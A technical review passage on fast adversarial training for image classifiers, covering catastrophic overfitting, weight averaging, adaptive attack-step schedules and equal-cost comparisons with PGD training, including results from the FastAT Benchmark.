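Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, measured how much a network relies on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. For each class, they calculated how much each last-layer feature contributes to the class score on attacked images. They compared these contributions between every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities. In PGD training at 8/255, this total was 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end of training. In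 single-step training, it fell to 2.1 after the collapse. This is only a correlation, and ordinary networks also score far lower than robust ones, so the total may fall because the network has lost its robustness. The PGD-trained network with a total of 9.0 still had 42.5% robust accuracy, which suggests that losing many shared features doesn't by itself cause a collapse.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a collapsed network to one with a backdoor, which gives an attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a small pattern called a trigger. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a trigger for the true class. When they penalised patterns common to a class's perturbations, FGSM-RS ended at 14.76% under AutoAttack at 16/255 instead of zero. One epoch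 of fine-tuning on clean images also reversed the collapse, though it tended to return. For a lasting remedy, they penalised weights far from their layer's average. This prevented the collapse in all three runs and gave 15.70%, compared with 19.55% reported for LAP. But their measurements fit the explanation poorly. The perturbations of different classes were clearly separate before the collapse and overlapped completely afterwards, whereas a trigger for the true class should keep them apart. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger makes up only a small part of each perturbation.

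### Weight drift

Pan studied the weights themselves. He trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved two sets of weights every 100 minibatches. One was the current weights w. The other was their running average, updated after each minibatch as

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

The collapse occurred at epochs 19–21 in three runs with different seeds. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout.

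Finer measurements showed that the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 minibatches before robustness dropped. The network tended to lose robustness first on images where it had a small margin between the correct class and the next. Testing with very short attacks did not reveal the collapse, since accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86% while the network failed against PGD-10.

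#### The interpolation test

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w-\bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Pan did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after, and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the paths to collapsed weights, the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. He concluded that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training does not push them back.

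The 7.5% change in the loss may be larger than it looks, because the benchmark's training procedure uses label smoothing of 0.4, which gives the wrong classes part of the target probability. With ten classes, the loss then can't fall below about 1.4, while random guessing gives 2.3. If Pan's measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change is between an eighth and a fifth of this range. The flat loss is also partly the collapse described another way, because the training loss uses FGSM, and FGSM no longer finds the harmful perturbations.

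Pan argues that the average stays robust because random drift cancels out. His informal proof assumes the drift is stationary but also lets it grow with the number of updates, and the average of a growing random walk grows too. A simpler explanation is that the average lags behind recent updates, since the latest 100 make up only about 5% of it. But this lag can't explain everything, because the average never collapsed during training in 7 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark.

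#### Resetting to the average

The remedy replaces the current weights with their average when robustness drops. Pan calls this a guard:

1. After each epoch, measure PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images.
2. Compare it with the best value so far.
3. If it is more than 8 points lower, set w ← w̄. Wait at least three epochs between resets and allow no more than five in total.

The benchmark's procedure already includes the validation test, so the guard adds no gradient passes there. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of each observed collapse it fell by at least 9.6 points. On one seed, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% under AutoAttack, while a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset an epoch later, and the run ended at 7.94%.

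Pan combined the guard with a training loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, measured by both NuAT's nuclear norm and a squared distance. This takes three forward passes per minibatch. A run lasted 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7–0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for multi-step training. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the guard, but none did with it, and average accuracy under AutoAttack with the guard was 50.45%.

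The evidence for the guard is weaker than this comparison suggests. Only one of the four guarded runs triggered any resets. One of the two unguarded runs that collapsed kept high validation accuracy throughout, so the guard could not have detected the problem. The guarded run with that seed survived without a reset, perhaps because small changes to the code alter the random numbers used in training. The best support comes from the seed that did need resets. Resetting it at a fixed epoch, without any detection, also saved it and gave 49.99%. Pan acknowledges that, with only four runs and no collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%.

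The guard also fails on plain FGSM training, where it reached only 38.34%. Pan attributes this to a consistent bias in the drift, which eventually pulls the average along with the weights. His measurements are limited in what they can explain, because he also made them on plain FGSM training, where his assumption of unbiased drift fails. The successful remedy uses a different training loss.

### Which accounts fit together

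Most of these accounts can describe different steps of one process. Combining easy and robust features encourages higher curvature in the network. High curvature makes FGSM overshoot, which lowers gradient alignment and produces abnormal examples. Once FGSM stops being an effective attack, the training loss does little to restore robustness, as Pan observed. The network would lose the shared features as a result.

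The data-feature and backdoor accounts differ on where the collapsed network gets its easy information. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues say it is in the images, and found that FGSM perturbations became meaningless noise after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues say it is in the perturbations. A direct test would be to add perturbations computed for images of one class to images of another. If the perturbations contain triggers, the collapsed network should tend to predict the class they came from. If the information is in the images, the network's predictions should mostly stay the same.

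Another disagreement is whether the weights drift randomly into the collapse or the training loss drives them there. Researchers could test this by restarting training many times from a checkpoint saved just before the collapse, using different minibatch orders and sizes. Random drift should take the weights in different directions and slow down when larger minibatches make the gradients less noisy, whereas the loss should drive them in much the same direction each time. Pan's three plain FGSM runs collapsed within two epochs of one another, and images lost their robustness in a partly similar order in two independent runs. Both results suggest that the loss drives the collapse, at least for plain FGSM.

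The evidence on layers also seems to conflict. Lin and colleagues found the most distortion in early layers, while Pan found that eight convolutions in the last two of the network's four stages accounted for 58% of the squared change in the weights. But those two stages contain about 94% of a ResNet-18's weights, so each early weight probably moved further on average. Pan also restored the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most, but this raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Restoring the early and late layers separately would test the layer explanation more directly.

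## Few-step, curriculum and adaptive attack budgets (2018–2026)

Single-step training fails when one gradient no longer points to a harmful perturbation. Multi-step attacks fail this way less often, but ten steps for every minibatch may be unnecessary. Early in training, almost any attack succeeds, and even later one step is enough for some images. Several methods therefore keep the multi-step attack but take fewer steps where extra ones add little.

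Each minibatch takes K + 1 gradient passes, K for the attack steps and one for the weight update. Suppose training uses 2 steps for 30 epochs, 5 steps for 40 epochs and 10 steps for the last 30. The average per minibatch is (30 × 3 + 40 × 6 + 30 × 11)/100 = 6.6 passes, compared with 11 for constant PGD-10. The whole run takes 660 epoch-equivalents instead of 1,100. Half of those go to the last 30 epochs, so weakening the early attacks further would save little. A schedule like this should outperform 60 epochs of constant PGD-10, which also take 660 epoch-equivalents. Most of the experiments below instead compare runs with equal numbers of epochs.

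### Two steps throughout

Studies disagree on whether a second attack step is worth the extra pass. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found PGD-2 3.3 points more robust than FGSM-RS and close to PGD-10. But Kim and colleagues and Lin, Yu and Liu found PGD-2 slightly less robust than FGSM-RS, and Teymourian and colleagues found it less robust than N-FGSM. In the last three studies, training with seven or ten steps gave about four to five points more robustness than training with two.

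Step length may explain part of the disagreement. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used two steps of half the budget each, which is just enough to reach the edge of the budget from the clean image. Shorter steps can leave much of the budget unused. In *Amata*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 with PGD-2, and it had only 31.70% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.31% for PGD-10 training. Its clean accuracy of 90.16% suggests that the training perturbations were weak. Its accuracy was only 13.36% under the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which uses the gap between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss, so PGD-20 overstated its robustness.

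Using more than ten attack steps in training seems to add little robustness. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, varying the number and size of PGD steps. When each step was one sixth of the budget, raising the number of steps from 10 to 40 hardly changed robustness. Twelve steps of that size are enough to cross from one edge of the budget to the other. With 20 steps, step sizes of a half or a quarter of the budget worked best.

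Two-step training can still lead to catastrophic overfitting at large perturbation budgets. Some of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-2 runs probably collapsed at 16/255, but Lin, Yu and Liu's PGD-2 networks were only about five points behind multi-step training, even at 32/255. So one successful run is weak evidence that a setting avoids catastrophic overfitting.

### Curriculum training

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) argued that a network trained on strong attacks from the start overfits to them. On CIFAR-10, they start with clean images, then train on PGD-1, PGD-2 and so on up to PGD-7. After each epoch they measure the share of validation images that withstand the current attack and all the shorter ones. After ten epochs without improvement, they restore the best weights and add a step to the attack. If all eight stages lasted equally long, training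 would average 4.5 passes per minibatch, compared with 8 for PGD-7.

The full method has two more parts. Each minibatch mixes examples from all the attacks used so far, because the network otherwise forgets the weaker ones. At test time, the classifier also rounds every pixel value to four bits, which leaves 16 brightness levels. Cai and colleagues report 69.27% robust accuracy for the full method and 46.18% for PGD-7 training. To count as robust, an image had to withstand PGD with up to 100 steps, a C&W attack and attacks made on other networks. Their ablation, with a 161-layer DenseNet, shows where the gain came from:

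| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 46.18% | 47.04% |
| Curriculum | 41.40% | 61.25% |
| Mixed minibatches | 33.82% | 35.33% |
| Curriculum and mixed minibatches | 1.20% | 69.27% |

The curriculum alone made the network almost five points less robust than PGD-7 training. With mixed minibatches and no rounding, robustness nearly vanished, although the same network withstood every PGD attack of up to seven steps on 73.05% of images. It resisted little beyond the training attacks, which looks like a multi-step form of catastrophic overfitting, two years before Wong and colleagues named the problem. Plain PGD-10 training failed in the same way on SVHN at 12/255, where one network reached 88% accuracy under PGD-10, 9% under PGD-50 and 5% under PGD-100. All these training attacks split the budget into equal steps and started from the clean image rather than a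 random point, which can make even ten steps too predictable.

The increase from 1.20% to 69.27% with rounding, without any change to the weights, is more likely to come from weakened attacks than from real robustness. Rounding turns small changes in a pixel into either no change or a jump, so gradients are little help to an attacker, and an attack can fail even though harmful perturbations exist. Cai and colleagues acknowledged that attackers had already broken rounding when it was used alone. When Wang, Ma and colleagues retested curriculum training on a wide network, the large gain disappeared.

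### Dynamic training and its convergence score

Wang, Ma and colleagues objected that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength, since extra steps can overshoot. They proposed a score for how far the search still has to go on each image:

$$c(x^k) = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\; \nabla_x L\rangle$$

Here x⁰ is the clean image, xᵏ is the perturbed image after k steps, and the gradient is taken at xᵏ. If the loss were linear with this gradient, the first term would be the most that any allowed perturbation could add to the loss relative to the clean image, and the second would be the amount that the current perturbation already adds. The score is the first term minus the second, which is the increase still available.

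A pixel with gradient g adds nothing to the score if it is already at the edge of the budget in the direction of g, and 2ε|g| if it is at the opposite edge. The score is therefore zero when every pixel is at the edge its gradient points to. It is also zero when the gradient vanishes, which can happen at a local maximum of the loss inside the budget or when the network is very confident in its prediction. Croce and Hein pointed out the second case as a weakness of PGD, because the attack then has no gradient to follow.

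On PGD-10 examples for CIFAR-10, the score tracked attack strength well, with the network's accuracy falling as the score approached zero. PGD also reached low scores much more easily at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. Wang, Ma and colleagues suspected that such strong early examples did harm, so they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust, and the change reduces training by 14%, from 1,320 epoch-equivalents to 1,140.

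Their full method, dynamic training, lowers the target score gradually:

$$c_t = \max\!\left(c_{\max} - \frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\; 0\right)$$

Each image's attack stops once its score falls below a target c_t, or after ten steps. On CIFAR-10 the target started at 0.5 and reached zero at epoch 100. If the loss has a single peak within the budget, the remaining error of training is provably proportional to the largest score allowed. This result supports searching accurately, but it doesn't explain why weak early attacks would improve the final network.

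They compared dynamic and curriculum training with the published PGD-7 network of Mądry and colleagues, using a wide residual network:

| Test | PGD-7 training | Curriculum training | Dynamic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.3% | 77.43% | 85.03% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 57.17% | 63.53% |
| PGD-20 | 45.8% | 46.06% | 48.70% |
| C&W | 46.8% | 42.28% | 47.27% |

Dynamic training's lead over PGD-7 shrinks from 7.4 points under FGSM to 2.9 under PGD-20 and 0.5 under C&W. Curriculum training goes from 1.1 points ahead to 4.5 behind. Networks that spend much of training on weak attacks look best against weak attacks, so the PGD figures probably overstate their advantage. The benefit of weak early attacks also shrank as the perturbation budget fell to 2/255, where the search is easy from the start.

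### Amata: a fixed schedule

Amata needs no score. Over T epochs the number of steps rises in a straight line, and the step length shrinks to match:

$$K_t = K_{\min} + (K_{\max}-K_{\min})\,\frac{t}{T}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\tau}{K_t}$$

On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues increased the number of attack steps from 2 to 10 over training and kept the total step length τ at 20/255. The first epochs use two steps of 10/255 and the last ones about ten steps of 2/255, so even the early attacks can reach the edge of the budget.

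They motivate the schedule with optimal control, treating the number of steps as a control that costs computing time. For a loss with one weight θ and one input x,

$$\ell(\theta,x) = \frac{\theta^2}{2} - \frac{(x-\theta)^2}{\theta^2+1}$$

the best schedule has an exact formula, K = 2τ/(θ² + 1). Training moves θ towards zero, which makes the loss curve more sharply in x. The search then needs shorter steps, and more of them to cover the same distance. Real networks also tend to develop higher curvature during adversarial training, though this example was chosen to behave that way.

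Ye and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with each method on the same hardware. The table includes friendly training, which stops each image's attack soon after it succeeds. Times are multiples of ordinary training:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2 | 90.16% | 31.70% | 13.36% | 3.3 |
| PGD-10 | 85.27% | 47.31% | 51.73% | 11.0 |
| Friendly | 89.30% | 41.34% | 41.16% | 6.9 |
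| Dynamic | 85.29% | 47.75% | 47.70% | 12.4 |
| Amata | 85.52% | 47.62% | 52.94% | 6.8 |

PGD-10 needs 11 passes per minibatch, while Amata averages about six steps, or seven passes. Amata therefore needs about 64% as many passes, which agrees closely with the 62% of PGD-10's time it took to become equally robust. This saving is useful but smaller than the one claimed in the abstract, where Amata takes a third to a half as long as traditional methods. That claim better fits the time needed to reach 45% robust accuracy, which was 3,045 seconds for Amata and 6,944 for PGD-10.

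The table doesn't include a network trained with six steps throughout, which would have taken about as long as Amata. So we can't tell whether the rising schedule matters or whether ten steps were more than this network needed.

Dynamic training took 13% longer than PGD-10, so it apparently doesn't shorten training, which the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) lists as a benefit of curriculum-based methods. The published algorithm stops perturbing images that reach the target score, but it keeps running passes on the whole minibatch until the last image is done. Once the target is zero, almost every minibatch needs all ten steps.

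Ye and colleagues also combined their schedule with free training on ImageNet, raising the number of repetitions from 2 to 4. The network reached 30% robust accuracy in 948 minutes instead of 1,318. After full training, its accuracy under PGD-50 was 0.3 points lower than with constant Free-4.

### Letting the gradient decide when to add steps

*Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also starts free training with few repetitions. Its method, DEAT, begins with one pass per minibatch, which amounts to ordinary training on slightly noisy images, and in its simplest version adds a repetition every three epochs. Twelve epochs then take 3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 30 passes over the training set, compared with 40 for ten epochs of Free-4. Training a PreAct-ResNet-18 took 5.8 minutes instead of 7.8, and accuracy under PGD-100 was one point lower, at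 42.94%.

M-DEAT, the automatic version, avoids having to choose a fixed interval for each task. It sums the absolute values of the pixel gradients over an epoch and adds a repetition when the total rises above its previous threshold. The gradients are already available, so this adds almost no computation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reason that a good adversarial example lies near a peak of the loss, where the gradient is small. With an ℓ∞ budget, however, the worst perturbation often lies at the edge, where the gradient can still be large. M-DEAT lacks the second term of the dynamic-training score, which corrects for this, so its total is a better measure of how steep the loss has become than of how good the attack is.

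They also trained the PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs with a stepwise learning rate, keeping the most robust checkpoint of each run:

| Training | Clean | PGD-100 | C&W | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 81.99% | 45.77% | 45.74% | 40.3 |
| Free-6 | 82.49% | 48.16% | 47.42% | 122.4 |
| M-DEAT | 84.57% | 47.81% | 47.58% | 100.5 |
| Friendly, up to 5 steps | 84.15% | 45.49% | 46.09% | 91.8 |
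| PGD-7 | 80.07% | 49.03% | 47.95% | 158.8 |
| PGD with M-DEAT's rule | 80.82% | 49.12% | 48.13% | 144.1 |

M-DEAT took 63% of PGD-7's training time. Its accuracy was within 0.4 points of PGD-7's under the C&W attack and 4.5 points higher on clean images. Applying the same rule to PGD itself cut training time by only 9%. Only MART, a loss that emphasises misclassified images, came near the reduction of up to 60% that the researchers claim, and its accuracy under PGD-100 fell from 54.23% to 48.98%.

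On a short cyclic schedule, M-DEAT lost its advantage over single-step training. It took 6.0 minutes and reached 43.36% accuracy under the C&W attack, while FGSM-RS took 5.6 minutes and reached 43.04%. Varying the number of steps seems worthwhile mainly in longer runs, where FGSM-RS falls behind.

A sharp rise in the gradient total can also be a sign of catastrophic overfitting. In an FGSM-RS run with steps of 12/255, the total rose sharply at epoch 23, just as robustness collapsed. Stopping training when the total rose too quickly gave 41.80% accuracy under PGD-100 over five seeds, compared with 40.47% for the PGD-5 check of Wong and colleagues.

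Teymourian and colleagues found an earlier signal, PertAlign, which is the cosine similarity between the pixel gradients at the start and end of a training step. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 minibatches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. A rule could use this warning to add a second step only when needed, but their own method, SORA, shortens the single step instead. A 2025 method that they cite also adjusts the step length for each image, based on how well the image's random noise aligns with the gradient. The most recent adaptive methods thus tend to vary the length of one step rather than the number of steps.

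### Stopping the attack image by image

Friendly adversarial training decides separately for each image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argued that PGD often pushes an image far past the decision boundary, into a region that belongs to another class. Fitting such an example can spoil the network's answers for ordinary images nearby. They look for the perturbation with the lowest loss among those that the network gets wrong by at least a small margin. The algorithm approximates this by stopping PGD early:

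1. Take ordinary PGD steps and check the network's prediction after each one.
2. When the prediction becomes wrong, take τ more steps and stop.
3. If it never becomes wrong, stop after K steps.

With τ = 0, an image the network already misclassifies receives no perturbation. Setting τ = K gives ordinary PGD-K. In tests on two networks, robust accuracy levelled off at about τ = 2, while clean accuracy kept falling as τ increased.

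Friendly training also produces a curriculum without a schedule. Early in training, attacks succeed almost immediately, and the average number of steps grows as the network becomes more robust. This average rose slightly at epochs 60 and 90, when the learning rate dropped. The method saves computation only if the code removes images from the minibatch once their attacks finish.

The main test used the same kind of wide network and attacks as the dynamic-training paper. Friendly training at 8/255 reached 89.34% on clean images and 65.52% under FGSM, the latter 9.4 points more than Mądry and colleagues' PGD-7 network. Its lead was only 0.3 points under PGD-20, and the two networks were within 0.02 points of each other under C&W. Friendly training therefore improved clean accuracy by two points without losing robustness to the stronger attacks, but its large lead under FGSM did not carry over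 to them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues concluded that robustness need not compromise accuracy on clean images, though their clean accuracy was still nearly six points below the roughly 95% that a wide network reaches with ordinary training.

With a training budget of 16/255 and a test budget of 8/255, friendly training's accuracy rose to 49.86% under PGD-20 and 48.65% under C&W. The PGD-7 network was trained at 8/255, so the two networks differ in both training method and training budget. Standard PGD training also improved slightly with a somewhat larger training budget, but its robustness dropped sharply at still larger budgets.

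Two other groups found that friendly training reduced robustness. Ye and colleagues found that its accuracy under PGD-20 was 6.0 points lower than that of PGD-10 training, though it took 63% of the time. They suggest that examples close to the decision boundary have too low a loss to train the network effectively. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that it was 3.5 points behind PGD-7 training under PGD-100 and 1.9 points behind under C&W. Their friendly training used at most five steps. Judging by PGD-7's time per pass, training with a constant five steps would have taken about 119 minutes, so stopping early saved only about a quarter of that time.

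Friendly training performs much better when combined with TRADES. On a wide network, Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured 55.98% accuracy under PGD-20 and 54.29% under C&W, compared with 56.61% and 54.47% for standard TRADES. Friendly training's best result in any of these tests came in the 50-epoch experiments, where the combination took 234 minutes instead of 456 and lost 0.9 points under PGD-100 and 0.5 under C&W.

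### Spending less on some images

*BulletTrain* (2021) identifies boundary examples during training, the images close to the network's decision boundary, and concentrates its attack steps on them. The network is unlikely to be fooled on an image far inside its class, and an image it already gets badly wrong has a high loss, so a long search would add little for either. The paper reports better trade-offs between accuracy and computing time than earlier efficient methods, but leaves choosing the number of steps for each image to future work.

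In 2022, Dolatabadi and colleagues applied coreset selection to adversarial training. The method trains on a weighted subset of the images, chosen so that its combined gradient stays close to that of the whole dataset. Training on half the images halves the number of passes per epoch for any attack, so this saving multiplies with the saving from a shorter attack. Selecting the subset also takes computation, so frequent reselection reduces the saving, but a subset kept too long may no longer represent the whole dataset as the weights change.

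## Comparing cheap and multi-step training at equal cost (2020–2026)

Whether a single-step method matches PGD training depends partly on what the experiment holds equal. Researchers use at least three versions of a fair comparison:

- With equal epochs, both networks see every image equally often. Over 100 epochs, PGD-10 takes 1,100 epoch-equivalents and FGSM-RS takes 200.
- With equal gradient passes, both runs take the same amount of computation, so PGD-10 gets only 18 epochs for every 100 of FGSM-RS.
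- With equal GPU time, the comparison also includes work that a count of passes misses, such as double backpropagation or loading stored perturbations. But the result then depends on the hardware and the code.

### One pair of methods, compared three ways

Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, timed ten methods on a V100 card, using both a long training schedule and a short one. Their results for PGD and FGSM-SDI show how a ranking can change. FGSM-SDI is a single-step method in which a small generator network chooses the starting point of each FGSM step. The long schedule has 110 epochs. Judging by the training times, the short one has about 30, and PGD takes ten steps. The figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

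| Comparison | PGD | FGSM-SDI |
|---|---|---|
| 110 epochs each | 48.93% in 265 minutes | 47.91% in 83 minutes |
| About 30 epochs each | 46.83% in 78 minutes | 46.21% in 24 minutes |
| Nearly equal time (short PGD run, long FGSM-SDI run) | 46.83% in 78 minutes | 47.91% in 83 minutes |

PGD is ahead by 1.0 point after 110 epochs and by 0.6 after 30, but when each method trains for about 80 minutes, FGSM-SDI is ahead by 1.1. FGSM-SDI needs three gradient passes per minibatch: one to give the generator a gradient, one for the FGSM step and one for the weight update. Excluding the generator's own training, the two runs in the last row therefore also use about the same number of gradient passes, roughly 330 epoch-equivalents each. The margins are weak evidence about which method is better, because they are small and the tables don't include the spread between runs.

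Comparing methods by passes can also give a different result from comparing them by training time. In *FastAT Benchmark*, GradAlign took 3.0 times as long as FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 but 4.4 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet, although it uses the same number of passes per minibatch on both.

### Robust overfitting and weak PGD baselines

PGD networks get worse if they train for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this robust overfitting is a dominant effect in adversarial training, unlike in ordinary deep learning. When they stopped PGD training early on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network misclassified 43.2% of test images under a PGD attack, compared with the published figure of 43.4% for TRADES. They concluded that virtually all the recent gains over plain PGD training could come from using an earlier checkpoint. Early stopping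 also reduced the error under attack from 31.1% to 28.4% for perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 128/255.

Rice and colleagues then tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including regularisation and data augmentation, but none alone improved significantly on early stopping. They also looked at double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network grows. It occurs in adversarially trained networks, but it didn't explain the overfitting they saw.

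Comparing a fast method with an overtrained PGD baseline, like the 200-epoch network of Cheng and colleagues, makes the fast method look better than it should. A shorter PGD run would have taken less time and produced a more robust network.

The learning-rate schedule determines how much a network can overfit. Jia and colleagues kept the rate at 0.1 for 100 epochs, divided it by 10 at epochs 100 and 105, and stopped at epoch 110. PGD-trained networks overfit mostly after the rate comes down, so on CIFAR-10, stopping ten epochs after the first cut works almost like early stopping. A long run gives single-step training more time to collapse, however. FGSM-RS had 42.92% accuracy under AutoAttack on the short schedule and 0.00% on the long one.

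That failure depends on the settings. In a separate comparison of starting points, Jia and colleagues report 42.20% for FGSM-RS with the same 51 minutes of training. They attribute the stability of random starts in that experiment to a suitable step size. The 0.00% in their main comparison therefore probably reflects a longer step, and retuning it would have produced a working baseline.

### FGSM-LAW and the effect of weight averaging

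The method that Jia and colleagues propose, FGSM-LAW, adds three things to single-step training. The first is a penalty on how much the network's response changes during the FGSM step, relative to the length of the step:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\|\delta-\eta\|_2^2}\Big(\|f(x+\delta)-f(x+\eta)\|_2^2+\|f_F(x+\delta)-f_F(x+\eta)\|_2^2\Big)$$

Here η is the random start, δ is the finished perturbation, f gives the network's outputs and f_F gives its internal features. The second is Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. The third is a selective form of weight averaging. For each minibatch, the training code divides accuracy on perturbed images by accuracy on clean ones. If the ratio exceeds 0.82, the code leaves the current weights out of the average, because a high ratio means that FGSM has stopped being an effective attack.

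Ordinary averaging did not save FGSM-RS in these tests, because the average included the collapsed weights and also ended at zero. Selective averaging kept 46.53% under AutoAttack and added one minute to training. For the full method, the penalty matters most:

| Training (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 110 epochs) | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 42.37% | 51 |
| With the penalty | 48.05% | 73 |
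| With the penalty and Cutout | 48.63% | 80 |
| With the penalty and selective averaging | 48.80% | 74 |
| FGSM-LAW (all three) | 49.22% | 81 |
| PGD | 48.93% | 265 |

Under AutoAttack, FGSM-LAW scores 0.3 points higher than PGD training in less than a third of the time, but the PGD network was trained without Cutout or weight averaging. Without weight averaging, FGSM-LAW scores 0.3 points lower than PGD. The choice of attack matters more, since FGSM-LAW leads by 4.1 points under PGD-50.

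On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-LAW reached 16.43% accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD reached 12.84%. This PGD baseline looks weak, because *FastAT Benchmark* reports 17.04% for PGD without averaging on the same type of network. Robust overfitting could explain part of the difference, because Jia and colleagues tested the last checkpoint of each run, while the benchmark tests the checkpoint that did best on separate validation images.

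GAT and NuAT both use their penalty twice, once in the attack and once in the weight update. In the same study, using it only in the update cut training from 102 minutes to 73 and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8 points for GAT's penalty and 0.3 points for NuAT's.

### Networks, extra data and leaderboards

A larger network can change the ranking even when the number of epochs stays the same. On the ResNet-18, Jia and colleagues measured 49.00% under AutoAttack for FGSM-PGI, about the same as PGD's 48.93%. On a WRN-34-10, PGD reached 51.67% and FGSM-PGI only 50.11%, though PGD took 31.9 hours to train and FGSM-PGI took 8.3. FGSM-LAW stayed ahead of PGD on the larger network, reaching 52.29% after 9.2 hours of training.

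FGSM-LAW fell behind PGD training on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 trained with FGSM-LAW at 4/255 had 30.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and one trained with PGD had 34.96%. Jia and colleagues call these results comparable, but the 4.8-point gap is larger than most differences between methods on CIFAR-10. However, FGSM-LAW took 62 hours instead of 211 and was 2.1 points more accurate on clean images.

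RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack at 8/255 and lists their architecture and any extra training data. The original FGSM-RS network ranks between the free-trained network and the PGD-7 network of Mądry and colleagues. But it is a small ResNet-18 trained on a short schedule, while the other two are wide networks trained for far longer. The ranking therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, and it doesn't account for training cost.

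Extra data can matter more than the choice between these methods. According to Rice and colleagues, their early-stopped PGD models ranked fifth among the CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein had tested by April 2020, but first among those that used no extra data. More recent top-ranked defences train on hundreds of millions of generated images, as *FastAT Benchmark* points out. The classifier's training time does not include the computation needed to generate those images.

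### The FastAT Benchmark

Chao Pan and Xin Yao released *FastAT Benchmark* in April 2026 to remove most of these differences. They reimplemented the methods in one codebase, banned extra data, and trained every network for 100 epochs at 8/255 with three random seeds. All runs used the same cyclic learning rate, minibatches of 128 images and label smoothing of 0.4. The network was a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. They kept the checkpoint from each run with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out validation images.

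The CIFAR-10 results cover 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training, one with weight averaging. These are the main ones, with standard deviations across the three runs:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 | 1.39 GB |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 1.39 GB |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 | 1.40 GB |
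| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 1.39 GB |
| FGSM-RS with ConvergeSmooth | 80.54% | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 | 1.95 GB |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 2,647 | 2.54 GB |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 1.90 GB |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 2.01 GB |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 1.30 GB |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 1.39 GB |

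The first five methods in the table took between about 1,800 and 2,000 seconds, so we can compare them at nearly equal GPU time. N-FGSM was 3.4 points more robust than free training and 4.7 points more robust than FGSM-RS on average. ConvergeSmooth was the most robust of the five and also the fastest. LIET took 43% longer than ConvergeSmooth and gained 1.4 points. GradAlign is hard to justify at this budget, because N-FGSM came within 0.2 points of it in about a third of the time.

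#### How much training did Free-m receive?

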